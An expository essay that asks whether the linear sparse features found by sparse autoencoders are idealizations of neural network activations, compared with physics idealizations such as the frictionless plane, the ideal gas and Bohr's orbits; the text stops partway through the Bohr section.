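# Linear sparse features as idealizations of neural network activations

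## What are linear sparse features?

Linear sparse features are units that interpretability researchers use to describe what goes on inside a neural network. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of calculations. The intermediate results are unlabeled lists of numbers, often thousands of numbers long, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Many researchers assume that each list is a sum of a few components from a very large set, and that each component represents one property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog.

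The assumption is at best roughly true. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not a universal law. Physics textbooks deliberately use similar approximations, such as ignoring the attraction between gas molecules or the friction on an inclined plane. Before we can judge whether linear sparse features are false in the same way, and whether that would justify using them, we need to establish what the description means.

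### Activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear rule such as ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes one list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position.

A vector is a list of n numbers that specifies a point in n-dimensional space, or equally the arrow from the origin to that point. For example, a list of two numbers specifies a point on a sheet of paper. A direction is a vector of length 1. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products. The result is their dot product. The activation (3, 4) extends 3 along the direction (1, 0) and 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Two directions at right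 angles have a dot product of zero, so moving an activation along one doesn't change how far it extends along the other. An n-dimensional space can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another.

The linear picture of an activation x is then

x = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₘ·dₘ + error

The d's are directions that stay the same for every input. The f's are coefficients that vary with the input, and only a few of them are above zero on any given input. The error is the difference between the activation and the weighted sum of the directions. Because of this error term, the equation holds for any vector and any set of directions. It becomes a substantive claim only when we add that the error is small, few coefficients are active, and the directions correspond to real properties of the input.

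Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when features correspond to directions in this way. They add that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Whether a text is in French, for example, is not a weighted sum of its letters, and a network may need several layers to compute it. The linear claim concerns only how the activation represents the result.

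Even this limited claim is a strong one, as an example from images shows. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activation for the third. Across ten such examples, the match was well above a baseline for the activations, while the raw pixels showed no such effect. Ten examples is a small sample, but the result is surprising for a highly nonlinear network. The paper also describes a subtraction version, in which subtracting "ball" from "pink ball" leaves roughly the same result as subtracting "elephant" from "pink elephant". If that holds in general, the network represents pink with the same direction whatever the object is.

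A map is linear if it has two properties, additivity and homogeneity. Additivity means that the vector for two things together is the sum of their separate vectors. Homogeneity means that doubling the strength of a feature doubles its contribution. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defined "superposition" as additivity, but interpretability researchers now mostly use the word for something narrower, discussed below.

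### Three claims under one name

The phrase "linear sparse features" combines three claims, about directions, sparsity and meaning, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions that combine by addition. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which linear features are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which they are the best representation of some concepts. Much of the evidence they list supports the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and adding a multiple of a single direction to an activation can shift a model's behaviour in an intended way. Neither result shows that a whole activation is a sum of feature directions.

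A property could have its own direction without being sparse. The token's position in the text, for example, might have a nonzero value at nearly every token. The case for sparsity is mostly an intuition about language. As Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) put it in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, any given piece of text expresses only a small fraction of the possible concepts.

People may not be able to say in words what each direction stands for. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts with no natural human description. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the space of activations (a line, or a flat region that several directions span). Further evidence is then needed to show whether the feature means anything. Researchers usually offer a written description of the feature and a score for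 how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues doubt this evidence because such scores can be high even on random structure.

### Superposition

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with n dimensions could hold only n features. That seems too few for a model that can write about subjects as different as medieval law and football. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This is called superposition, and it is possible because a high-dimensional space has far more than n such directions. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings on the others also change slightly.

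Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Put three features on a sheet of paper, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. Suppose a later part of the network reads each feature by taking the dot product with its direction and replacing negative results with zero.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Readings on d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the threshold at zero |
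|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readings are exact, because the interference is all negative and the threshold removes it. Three features then fit into two dimensions without error. When two features are active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both readings are 0.5 instead of 1. If the strengths are unequal, the weaker feature can be missed entirely. For example, if feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the reading on d₂ is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the threshold sets to zero. When all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input. The readings are therefore inexact whenever more than one feature is active, even though the activation is exactly a sum of fixed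 directions with no error term.

The trade-off is a good one when features are rarely active. If each of the three features is independently active on 1 per cent of inputs, then about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on 30 per cent of inputs, the share is about a third. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, and the results were consistent with this arithmetic. With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, a network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5 per cent of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Networks without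 the ReLU showed no superposition, because representing more features than there are dimensions never improves a purely linear network's performance.

These were toy networks, where the experimenters chose the features. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. The usual evidence is that neurons (single entries of the activation) are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. But polysemantic neurons can have other causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one. The feature directions can all be at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to a mixture of features, even though no two features interfere.

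### Storing a feature and reading it back

In the triangle example, when features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, their readings are both 0.5. The true strengths can still be recovered from the activation if we know that at most two features are active and that strengths are never negative. The activation lies between the directions of features 1 and 2, so those must be the active ones. Each reading is then that feature's strength minus half of the other's, which gives two equations in two unknowns, with the solution 1 and 1. The activation therefore contains enough information to determine the strengths, but a single dot product per feature doesn't recover them.

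Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation is the claim that the activation is a sum of feature directions weighted by the features' values. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature has a fixed vector, called a probe, whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value to within a small tolerance. Elhage and colleagues had moved from the first claim to the second without comment, reasoning that a neuron in the next layer computes such a dot product. Papers use these terms differently. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) uses a definition of "linearly represented" from earlier work by Hänni and colleagues, which matches what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility.

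The probe for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy", two features whose directions overlap. A probe for cat at right angles to the happy direction recovers cat perfectly, and the same holds for happy with the roles swapped. They prove that in principle a feature's direction and its probe can be almost at right angles, while the directions of all the features almost coincide. This requires long vectors. If directions and probes all have length 1 and the tolerance shrinks towards zero, each feature and its probe nearly share one direction, and different features are nearly at right angles, as in the ordinary picture.

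How many features can fit in a layer depends on how they are read out. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, two sparse features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas the best purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. More generally, let m be the number of features and k the number active at once. Garg and colleagues give bounds on the number of dimensions n the layer needs, up to constant factors. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a newer bound that requires fewer dimensions.

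| How the features are read | What must hold | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear optimization (classical compressed sensing) | Exact recovery for every combination of k features | k·log(m/k) suffice |
| Linear probes (Garg and colleagues) | Small error for every combination of k features | k²·log m suffice; about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary |
| Linear readout along random directions (Vompa) | Small error, with high probability, for any one given combination | k·log m suffice |

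The square in the middle row comes from the worst case, in which all k active features in some combination may push a reading the same way. To keep the total interference below a tolerance ε even then, each pair of features can overlap by no more than about ε/k, and the number of dimensions this takes grows with the square of k/ε. Vompa does not cover this worst case. For one given set of active features and randomly chosen directions, some of the interference is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels and the total grows only with the square root of k.

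The difference is large. For a million features with ten active, a tolerance of 0.5, and a 1 per cent chance that the random directions fail, the formula from the proof by Garg and colleagues gives about 26,000 dimensions. Vompa's formula, with no noise, gives about 1,500. With a hundred features active, the figures are about 2.6 million and 15,000. Both formulas give a sufficient number of dimensions, and the number actually required may be a good deal lower. Vompa argues that networks typically operate in the case of one combination at a time. That seems right for ordinary inputs, though a trained network's directions are not random. For example, Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December", which tend to occur together, can end up with similar directions. This helps when both occur, but not when a text discusses Christmas in July.

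Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a threshold or a ReLU to a linear probe does not change the order of growth in the middle row, but constants can still matter a great deal. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) fixes the width and finds that the number of features that fit is exponential in n/k when n is much larger than k·log k. The constant in the exponent depends on the error criterion and the position of the threshold. For a unit that should fire only when several features are active together, a threshold at the midpoint reduces the tolerable number of features from m to the fourth root of m, for example from a million to about 32.

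All of these bounds allow a layer to store exponentially many features, so limited capacity is not a good objection to the linear picture. Computing with stored features is harder than storing them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reviews explicit constructions for doing so. One handles circuits of width around n^1.5, and another gets close to n² by applying a threshold after every stage.

### Sparse autoencoders

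So far we have taken the directions as given, but in a trained network researchers have to infer them from the activations. Finding a set of directions such that each data point can be reconstructed from only a few of them is an old problem called sparse coding. Work on it began with images and the visual cortex and moved on to language well before large language models. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues replaced dense word vectors with sparse ones. Precision on a test of whether people could interpret individual dimensions rose from 46 to 92 per cent.

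The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the version now in common use. It is a small network with two parts, which researchers train on a great many activations from one place in the larger network:

- The encoder computes z = ReLU(W·x + b), a list of nonnegative numbers several times longer than x. Each entry of z belongs to one unit, or latent.
- The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …, usually plus a constant vector. The directions d are the dictionary, and training adjusts them together with W and b.

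The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. In the standard version, training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

on average over the activations. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every bit of activity, at a rate λ that the researcher chooses. What one really wants to penalize is the number of active latents, but a count does not change when a strength moves from 0.8 to 0.7, so it gives the training procedure, which works by small adjustments, nothing to follow. The L1 penalty does, at the cost of a bias. For a single latent whose direction is exactly right and whose true strength is f, the loss is (f − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = f − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9. Researchers call this shrinkage. They also usually fix the length of the dictionary directions at 1,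 since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making every z tiny and every direction long.

A TopK SAE avoids the penalty. It keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each activation, sets the others to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150. This eliminates shrinkage, but it uses the same number of active latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or a word with a lot of meaning.

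In both versions the encoder reads the features in a single step, so Vompa counts standard SAEs as linear readers. In the triangle, an encoder that simply read along the three true directions would return 0.5 and 0.5 for the pair of features at strength 1. The rebuilt activation would be half as long as the original, and the other half would be reconstruction error. A large reconstruction error can therefore come from the encoder, even when the activation fits the linear sparse picture exactly. Vompa suggests that language models may hold features packed more densely than a standard SAE can read.

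Good reconstruction is also limited evidence. By design, an SAE can only output a sparse sum of directions, whatever the data look like. Joshi and colleagues point out that training yields a sparse basis that reconstructs the training data well, but that this does not establish that the basis is the only one that does so or that its members are the network's own concepts. For this reason, "latent" refers to a unit of the SAE and "feature" to a property that the network is supposed to represent. Whether a given latent matches any feature is an open question.

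A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict a network component's output from that component's input. Its latents therefore describe a step in the computation, while an SAE's describe a single activation.

### The assumptions built in

Describing a network with such a dictionary requires the following assumptions. Researchers have reported counterexamples to some of them. Training the dictionary also introduces distortions, such as absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs where both should.

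- **Additivity.** Features combine by plain addition, and the contribution of one does not depend on which others are active.
- **One dimension per feature.** A single number, the strength along one line, captures everything that the activation holds about the feature.
- **Sparsity.** Only a small fraction of the features are active on any input.
- **Fixed directions.** A feature has the same direction in every context.
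- **A finite dictionary.** There is a definite list of features, and a dictionary of the chosen size is large enough to hold it.

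## What is an idealization, and what kinds are there?

An idealization is a false assumption that someone builds into a model on purpose, usually to make something complicated easier to calculate or understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives frictionless planes, point masses and fully rational agents as examples. If the assumptions behind a dictionary of features are idealizations, showing that they are false isn't enough to discredit them.

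*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. The word "intentional" separates an idealization from a mistake. A physicist who ignores the friction on an ice rink is idealizing if she knows the ice has some and mistaken if she believes it has none, even if she writes the same equation in both cases. A mistake can also become an idealization later. Physicists once took Newton's mechanics to be exactly true, and engineers now use it for bridges knowing that it isn't.

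It isn't obvious whether linear sparse features are an idealization or a hypothesis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists features among the working assumptions of interpretability researchers, and the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* presents linear representation as a hypothesis. A researcher who assumes that every feature is a direction is idealizing if they know of counterexamples and keep the assumption because it helps, but not if they hope it is right. They may train the same SAE in either case. The comparison with physics depends on whether the assumption would still be worth keeping once everyone agreed that it was false.

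### Abstraction and approximation

The philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones defines idealization as misrepresentation and abstraction as mere omission, a distinction that Stuart and Kozlov (2024) adopt in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*. A description of a sliding block that doesn't mention its colour is an abstraction, because it is incomplete but contains no falsehood. A model of the solar system that gives only the positions of the planets over time is another abstraction. If the model also treats the planets as perfect spheres, it is an idealization as well.

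The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright and Uskali Mäki, count it as abstraction even when a model neglects a factor that affects the outcome. Abstraction and idealization are easy to confuse because the same formula can be either. For example, gravity contributes g·sin θ to the acceleration of a block on a slope at angle θ, where g is about 9.81 metres per second squared. This statement is an abstraction because it is true but leaves out friction. It would be an idealization to say that the block's total acceleration is g·sin θ, since that is false on any real slope.

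An approximation is an inexact description. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, contrasts it with an idealization, which on his account is a second system, real or fictitious, that stands in for the one we care about. He illustrates this with a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. With k as the coefficient of friction, its speed after time t is

v = (g/k)·(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

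When k is small and the fall has just begun, the first term is nearly the whole answer, so v = gt closely approximates the real body's speed. With k = 0.1, the full formula gives 9.3 metres per second after one second and v = gt gives 9.8, but after ten seconds they give 62 and 98. If we imagine another body that falls in a vacuum, v = gt describes that body exactly, and the imaginary body is an idealization of the real one. Norton calls this step promotion. The reverse step, demotion, discards the imaginary body and keeps the formula.

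A single statement about an SAE can involve all three. Suppose that a researcher describes the activation at the word "tribunal" in a French court report like this:

*The activation is 6 times the direction for French plus 3 times the direction for legal language.*

The statement is an abstraction because it leaves out how the earlier layers produced the strengths 6 and 3. It is an approximation because the activation also contains a reconstruction error. If the two directions are at right angles, and the error has length 2 and is at right angles to both, then the activation has length 7, since 6² + 3² + 2² = 7². The error is 29 per cent of the activation's length but only 8 per cent of its squared length, so how good the approximation seems depends on the measure. Norton sets no general limit on acceptable error, noting that a 10 per cent error may be good in one context and egregious in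 another.

Finally, the statement is an idealization if the researcher takes it to describe an imaginary network in which French always has this one direction and simply adds to whatever else is present. That network has no error term. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, moves between the two readings within a few lines. It starts from the premise that activations are sums of features, which is a claim about the network, but then sets the task of minimizing the reconstruction error, which requires only an approximation.

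A cautious researcher can always demote the idealization by giving up the imaginary network and claiming only that the activation is close to 6·d₁ + 3·d₂. Then d₁ need no longer stand for anything. Norton describes a similar choice about caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century scientists took heat to be. An antirealist regards the old theory as an inexact description and thinks "caloric" refers to nothing. A realist can hold that "caloric" referred to heat all along, though the theory worked only where heat and work do not convert into each other.

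Promotion can fail, as in Norton's example of a sphere of radius 1 that is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, so this value is a good approximation for any very long ellipsoid. But the shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder in place of a very long ellipsoid therefore gives a ratio about 15 per cent too low, however long the ellipsoid is.

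Something similar can happen with dictionaries. If we keep adding directions to reduce the reconstruction error on a fixed collection of activations, we could eventually give each activation its own direction. A TopK SAE with k = 1 could then reconstruct every activation perfectly from one active latent, but the dictionary would just be a catalogue of the activations, and two French texts would no longer share a direction for French. A falling error therefore doesn't show that larger dictionaries are approaching some ideal set of features.

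### The inclined plane

Whether a falsehood does harm depends on the question. A block that slides down a slope has acceleration

a = g·(sin θ − μ·cos θ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on the two surfaces. The frictionless model sets μ to zero. The table compares the two, in metres per second squared, for a block that starts at rest. It uses the same μ for a resting block and a moving one, although friction on a resting block is usually somewhat stronger.

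| Slope | μ | Frictionless model | With friction | Error of the frictionless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.01 | 4.91 | 4.82 | 1.8 per cent too high |
| 30° | 0.1 | 4.91 | 4.06 | 21 per cent too high |
| 5° | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 13 per cent too high |
| 5° | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0 | Predicts sliding, but the block stays put |

In the first row, the frictionless model is good enough for most purposes. On a slope 2 metres long, it gives a time to the bottom of 0.903 seconds instead of 0.911. In the last row, the formula with friction gives a negative acceleration, −0.12, which means that a block already moving slows down. If it starts at 1 metre per second, it stops after about 4 metres, whereas on the frictionless slope it would keep speeding up. A block at rest has zero acceleration, because friction just balances gravity.

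As long as the block slides, the relative error of the frictionless model is μ/(tan θ − μ). Whether we can ignore friction therefore depends on how μ compares with tan θ, the steepness of the slope. With μ = 0.1, the error reaches 100 per cent when the slope drops to about 11 degrees, and below 5.7 degrees a resting block doesn't slide at all.

Even in the last row, some of the frictionless model's predictions are correct. A 1-kilogram block on a 5-degree slope presses on the surface with a force of 9.8 newtons, with or without friction. An engineer can therefore use the model to work out whether the slope will bear the block's weight, but not whether the block will need a brake. Norton makes the same point with a clay brick, which can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not if we want to know how it floats.

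The same reasoning applies to a reconstruction error. A language model scores every possible next token and tends to pick the one with the highest score. Suppose that leaving out the error changes each score by at most 0.1. A top token that leads by 2 will stay on top, but one that leads by 0.15 may not. The same dictionary can therefore be adequate for explaining why a model answered in French but not why it chose one French word over a near-synonym.

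It is also safe to reason from the frictionless model because the real block's behaviour gets steadily closer to the ideal as μ falls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Laymon made this kind of convergence a general condition for applying conclusions about an ideal case to a real one. The toy networks meet a version of this condition, because the experimenters can make the artificial features, and so the interference, as rare as they like. Nobody has the same control over a large language model, because the text determines how often its features occur.

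Calling a distortion an idealization therefore doesn't by itself justify it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, responds to Cynthia Rudin's claim that explanations of black-box AI models must be wrong, and that people should therefore stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and then asks which distortions are acceptable. She finds that the leading feature-importance methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, fail as idealizations. So do counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. These methods don't use dictionaries of internal features, so her verdict doesn't carry over to SAEs, but the same kind of scrutiny applies to them.

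### Weisberg's three kinds

Weisberg sorts idealizations by what scientists want from them.

| Kind | Aim | Justification | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galilean | A problem simple enough to solve | The full problem is too hard for now | Until better methods allow scientists to remove the falsehood |
| Minimalist | An explanation that contains only the core causal factors | The rest makes no difference to what the model explains | Can be permanent |
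| Multiple-models | Several goals that no single model can serve | Each model serves its own goal well | As long as the goals conflict |

Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, conclude that idealization isn't one unified concept, because each kind needs its own justification. A claim that linear features are an idealization therefore needs to specify which of the three kinds is meant, since each leads to different expectations about what researchers should find.

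Galilean idealization is named after Galileo's habit of simplifying whatever was too difficult to treat in full. The frictionless plane is an example, which we correct by putting the friction term back. Philosophers call such a correction de-idealization, though *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua 2026) argues that the standard account of it is itself too idealized. Ernan McMullin, whose 1985 paper made the term "Galilean idealization" standard, thought that successful corrections are evidence that the original model roughly fits the real structure of its object. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi 2022), a class handout on McMullin, calls this argument "a cheap way out". Adding enough terms will improve the fit of almost any model, so there is some reason for suspicion. McMullin answers that the corrections must not be ad hoc.

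If linear features are a Galilean idealization, they are provisional. We should expect researchers to improve the description by correcting its mistakes, such as treating features that need two dimensions as one-dimensional. Enlarging the dictionary wouldn't count as a correction, because it lowers the error whether or not the linear description is right.

A minimalist idealization doesn't need correcting. The model falsely treats the block as a single point, but as long as the block slides without tipping over, its size makes no difference to its acceleration, so an explanation of the acceleration can leave size out permanently. Michael Strevens has built a theory of explanation around the factors that make a difference, and Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend distortions that can't be removed without dismantling the model. Walmsley (2018), in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*,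 objects that Weisberg's minimalist kind is too minimal.

Reading linear features this way means claiming that whatever the dictionary leaves out or distorts makes no difference to the behaviour we want to explain. If we removed the reconstruction error and ran the later layers, the behaviour should stay the same. The size of the error isn't enough to tell us whether it will, because the later layers may not respond to a large error and may amplify a small one.

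In the third kind, scientists keep several incompatible models of the same thing. Nuclear physicists, for example, treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid when they estimate the energy that holds it together, but as particles in separate energy levels when they explain why certain numbers of protons and neutrons are especially stable. Walmsley thinks Weisberg's account of this kind of idealization misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists such as weather forecasters run several models on the same question.

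On this reading, a small dictionary, a large one and a description without fixed directions could all be worth keeping, and disagreement between them wouldn't refute any of them. But we would have to give up the idea that the network has one definite list of features. "This model has a feature for French" would be shorthand for a statement about one dictionary and its uses.

The same model can be a different kind of idealization depending on what its user intends. The frictionless plane is Galilean for someone who plans to add friction later, and minimalist for an engineer who only needs the force on the slope. Likewise, a researcher could treat additivity as a permanent simplification and dictionary size as a temporary one.

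### A target that researchers can read exactly

Researchers can inspect and alter a neural network more precisely than physicists can a block or a gas. A physicist has to estimate μ from experiments, can never list every force on a real block, and can't remove the friction from a real slope and then restore it unchanged. A researcher with access to a network can read every weight and activation exactly as the computer stores them. The researcher can then subtract the reconstruction from the original activation to get the reconstruction error, add the error back, and run the network again.

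A Galilean idealization simplifies a system that is too hard to work with directly, but the difficulty is different for neural networks than in physics. Physicists often use a simplified model because they can't solve the equations for the real system. Running a network already solves its equations, and describing an activation with an SAE takes extra computation. Linear features may instead make the network easier to understand, but progress in understanding is harder to measure than the time a calculation takes.

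For any input they run, researchers can record every number in the activation and calculate exactly how far the dictionary's reconstruction is from it. But there is no list of true features to compare the latents with. Any measured error is also an average over only the inputs that someone has run. These are a tiny sample of the possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens.

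## Which idealizations did physics keep, which did it give up, and why?

Physicists still use the ideal gas law, which no real gas obeys exactly. They no longer believe in the electron orbits of Niels Bohr's atom, although Bohr used them to predict the colours of hydrogen's light almost perfectly. Whether an idealization survives therefore depends on what its false assumption is about and how much of the model is left once someone corrects it, as well as on its accuracy.

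### The ideal gas

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the absolute temperature and R the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. It assumes that molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another. Real molecules attract each other at a short distance, which lowers the pressure, and repel each other on contact, which raises it.

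In 1873, Johannes van der Waals corrected both assumptions with two constants for each gas:

(P + an²/V²)·(V − nb) = nRT

Here b is the volume that a mole of molecules makes unavailable, and a measures their attraction. If both are zero, we get the ideal gas law back. A more systematic correction is the virial expansion, which for one mole of gas is

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The coefficient B depends on the forces between pairs of molecules, C also depends on interactions within groups of three, and so on. The constants for carbon dioxide in LibreTexts' *A9*, a table of gas data, give a B of about −122 cubic centimetres per mole at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The table below uses this value, with a and b calculated from the critical point of carbon dioxide, the temperature and pressure at which its liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Pressures are in atmospheres.

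| Volume of one mole | Ideal gas law | Virial, B only | Van der Waals | Ideal gas law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.4 to 0.5 per cent |
| 1 litre | 24.6 | 21.6 | 22.1 | 11 to 14 per cent |
| 0.25 litres | 98.5 | 50.4 | 61.1 | 61 to 95 per cent |

In the last row, the two corrections differ by about 20 per cent, so the gas is too dense for B alone to be accurate. In the thinner gas, the error is nearly proportional to the density. Luo and Chua describe the ideal gas law as the limit of van der Waals's equation as a and b go to zero. Both constants are fixed for a given gas, but spreading the gas over a larger volume has the same effect as shrinking them, because they change the pressure only through b/V and a/(RTV).

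Van der Waals's equation also predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid, whereas the ideal gas law doesn't predict condensation at any pressure. The equation is still an idealization, and its predictions are often inaccurate, but physicists can keep correcting the model without giving up molecules. Hellmann (2017), in *Nonadditive three-body potential and third to eighth virial coefficients of carbon dioxide*, calculated the forces among three molecules in 9,401 arrangements and used them to derive further virial coefficients. At the critical temperature, about 304 kelvin, the resulting pressure is within 0.08 per cent of the value from the standard empirical equation at 200 kilograms per cubic metre, slightly denser than the last row of the table. At the critical density, 468 kilograms per cubic metre, the difference is 4.6 per cent. The agreement is close at the lower density partly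 because Hellmann chose the formula for the three-molecule forces to reproduce empirical pressures in that range.

An idealization can have a small error even when its assumption is far from true. With the same constants for carbon dioxide, B is zero at about 720 kelvin, so the ideal gas law is unusually accurate there. The molecules still attract and repel each other, but the two effects on the pressure cancel. Someone who concluded that the molecules hardly interact would get other things badly wrong, such as how quickly a smell spreads through the gas, because that depends on how often molecules collide, and points without forces would never collide.

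### The frictionless fluid

In the middle of the eighteenth century, Jean le Rond d'Alembert calculated the force on a solid body in a steady stream of fluid without friction. The answer was zero. This is easiest to see for wind blowing across a round pole. If U is the wind speed, the frictionless theory gives a speed of 2U·sin θ at the surface, where θ is the angle from the point that faces the wind. Faster flow means lower pressure, so with ρ as the density of the air, the pressure at the surface differs from that of the surrounding air by

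½ρU²·(1 − 4 sin²θ)

Sin θ is the same at 30 and 150 degrees, so every point on the front has a matching point on the back with equal pressure, and the two pushes cancel. A real wind of 10 metres per second pushes on a pole 10 centimetres thick with roughly 7 newtons per metre of length.

Physicists had equations for fluids with friction, or viscosity, by the 1840s, but air and water have so little viscosity that it was hard to see how friction could cause so much drag. In 1904, Ludwig Prandtl explained that the air touching a surface sticks to it, however low the viscosity, so the speed must rise from zero to that of the wind within a thin boundary layer. In the same wind, the layer on a flat plate is about 2 millimetres thick at a distance of 10 centimetres from the front edge. Friction hardly matters outside this layer. On a round pole, the slow air in the layer can't keep moving against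 the rising pressure towards the back, so the layer separates from the surface and leaves a wake of low pressure, which causes most of the drag.

Engineers learned from Prandtl's theory where they could keep ignoring friction. They can calculate the lift on a thin wing from a frictionless flow if they add the condition that the air leaves the sharp rear edge smoothly. To calculate the drag, they need the boundary layer. Luo and Chua cite the philosopher John Earman's rule that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealizations. Lift passes this test because it remains when we put friction back, but zero drag disappears.

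An idealization can fail even when the quantity it neglects is small. As viscosity decreases, the drag on a thin plate edge-on to the wind falls towards zero, as d'Alembert's result requires, but the drag on the round pole does not, because the wake remains however thin the boundary layer becomes. Like Norton's stretched ellipsoid, the pole gets closer to the ideal case in one respect without approaching its behaviour.

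### Independent electrons

Around 1900, Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of non-interacting particles, and in the late 1920s Arnold Sommerfeld rebuilt the model on quantum mechanics. Ignoring interactions looks much less justified for these electrons than for an ordinary gas, because the energy of repulsion between neighbouring electrons is about as large as their energy of motion. Yet Sommerfeld's model correctly predicts that the electrons' contribution to a cold metal's heat capacity is proportional to temperature. For sodium, the measured contribution is only about a quarter larger than predicted.

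Lev Landau explained this in the 1950s, with a theory he first developed for liquid helium. No two electrons can occupy the same state, so in a cold metal they fill all the states up to a certain energy, called the Fermi level. An electron with a small energy ε above that level can lose at most ε in a collision, because the states below the level are full. If it loses energy ω, the electron it hits gains ω and must also end up in an empty state, so that second electron must have started less than ω below the level. The number of electrons in that range is proportional to ω, and adding them up for all values of ω from 0 to ε gives a collision rate proportional to ε². Collisions therefore become very rare near the Fermi level, even though the force between the electrons is as strong as ever.

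The repulsion still matters, because each moving electron pushes others out of its way. Landau imagined turning the repulsion on gradually and argued that each state of the independent electrons would turn into a state of quasiparticles, each of which is an electron together with the disturbance around it. A quasiparticle has the charge and spin of an electron but a different mass. Physicists can therefore keep the formulas of the old model and change only the mass, which is about a quarter larger in sodium (partly because the vibrating atoms also slow the electrons) and several hundred times larger in some compounds of cerium and uranium.

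This correction kept most of the mathematics but applied it to quasiparticles instead of electrons. A physicist in 1930 could correctly use the original model to predict heat capacities, but would have been wrong to infer from its success that electrons barely repel each other. The quasiparticle model has limits too. In a superconductor, electrons bind into pairs, and in an extremely thin wire, charge and spin can travel at different speeds, so no single quasiparticle carries both.

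### Bohr's orbits

In Bohr's model of 1913, the electron in a hydrogen atom moves around a fixed nucleus in one of a series of allowed orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It gives off light only when it jumps to a lower orbit. The wavelength λ of the light for a jump from orbit n to orbit m is

1/λ = R·(1/m² − 1/n²)

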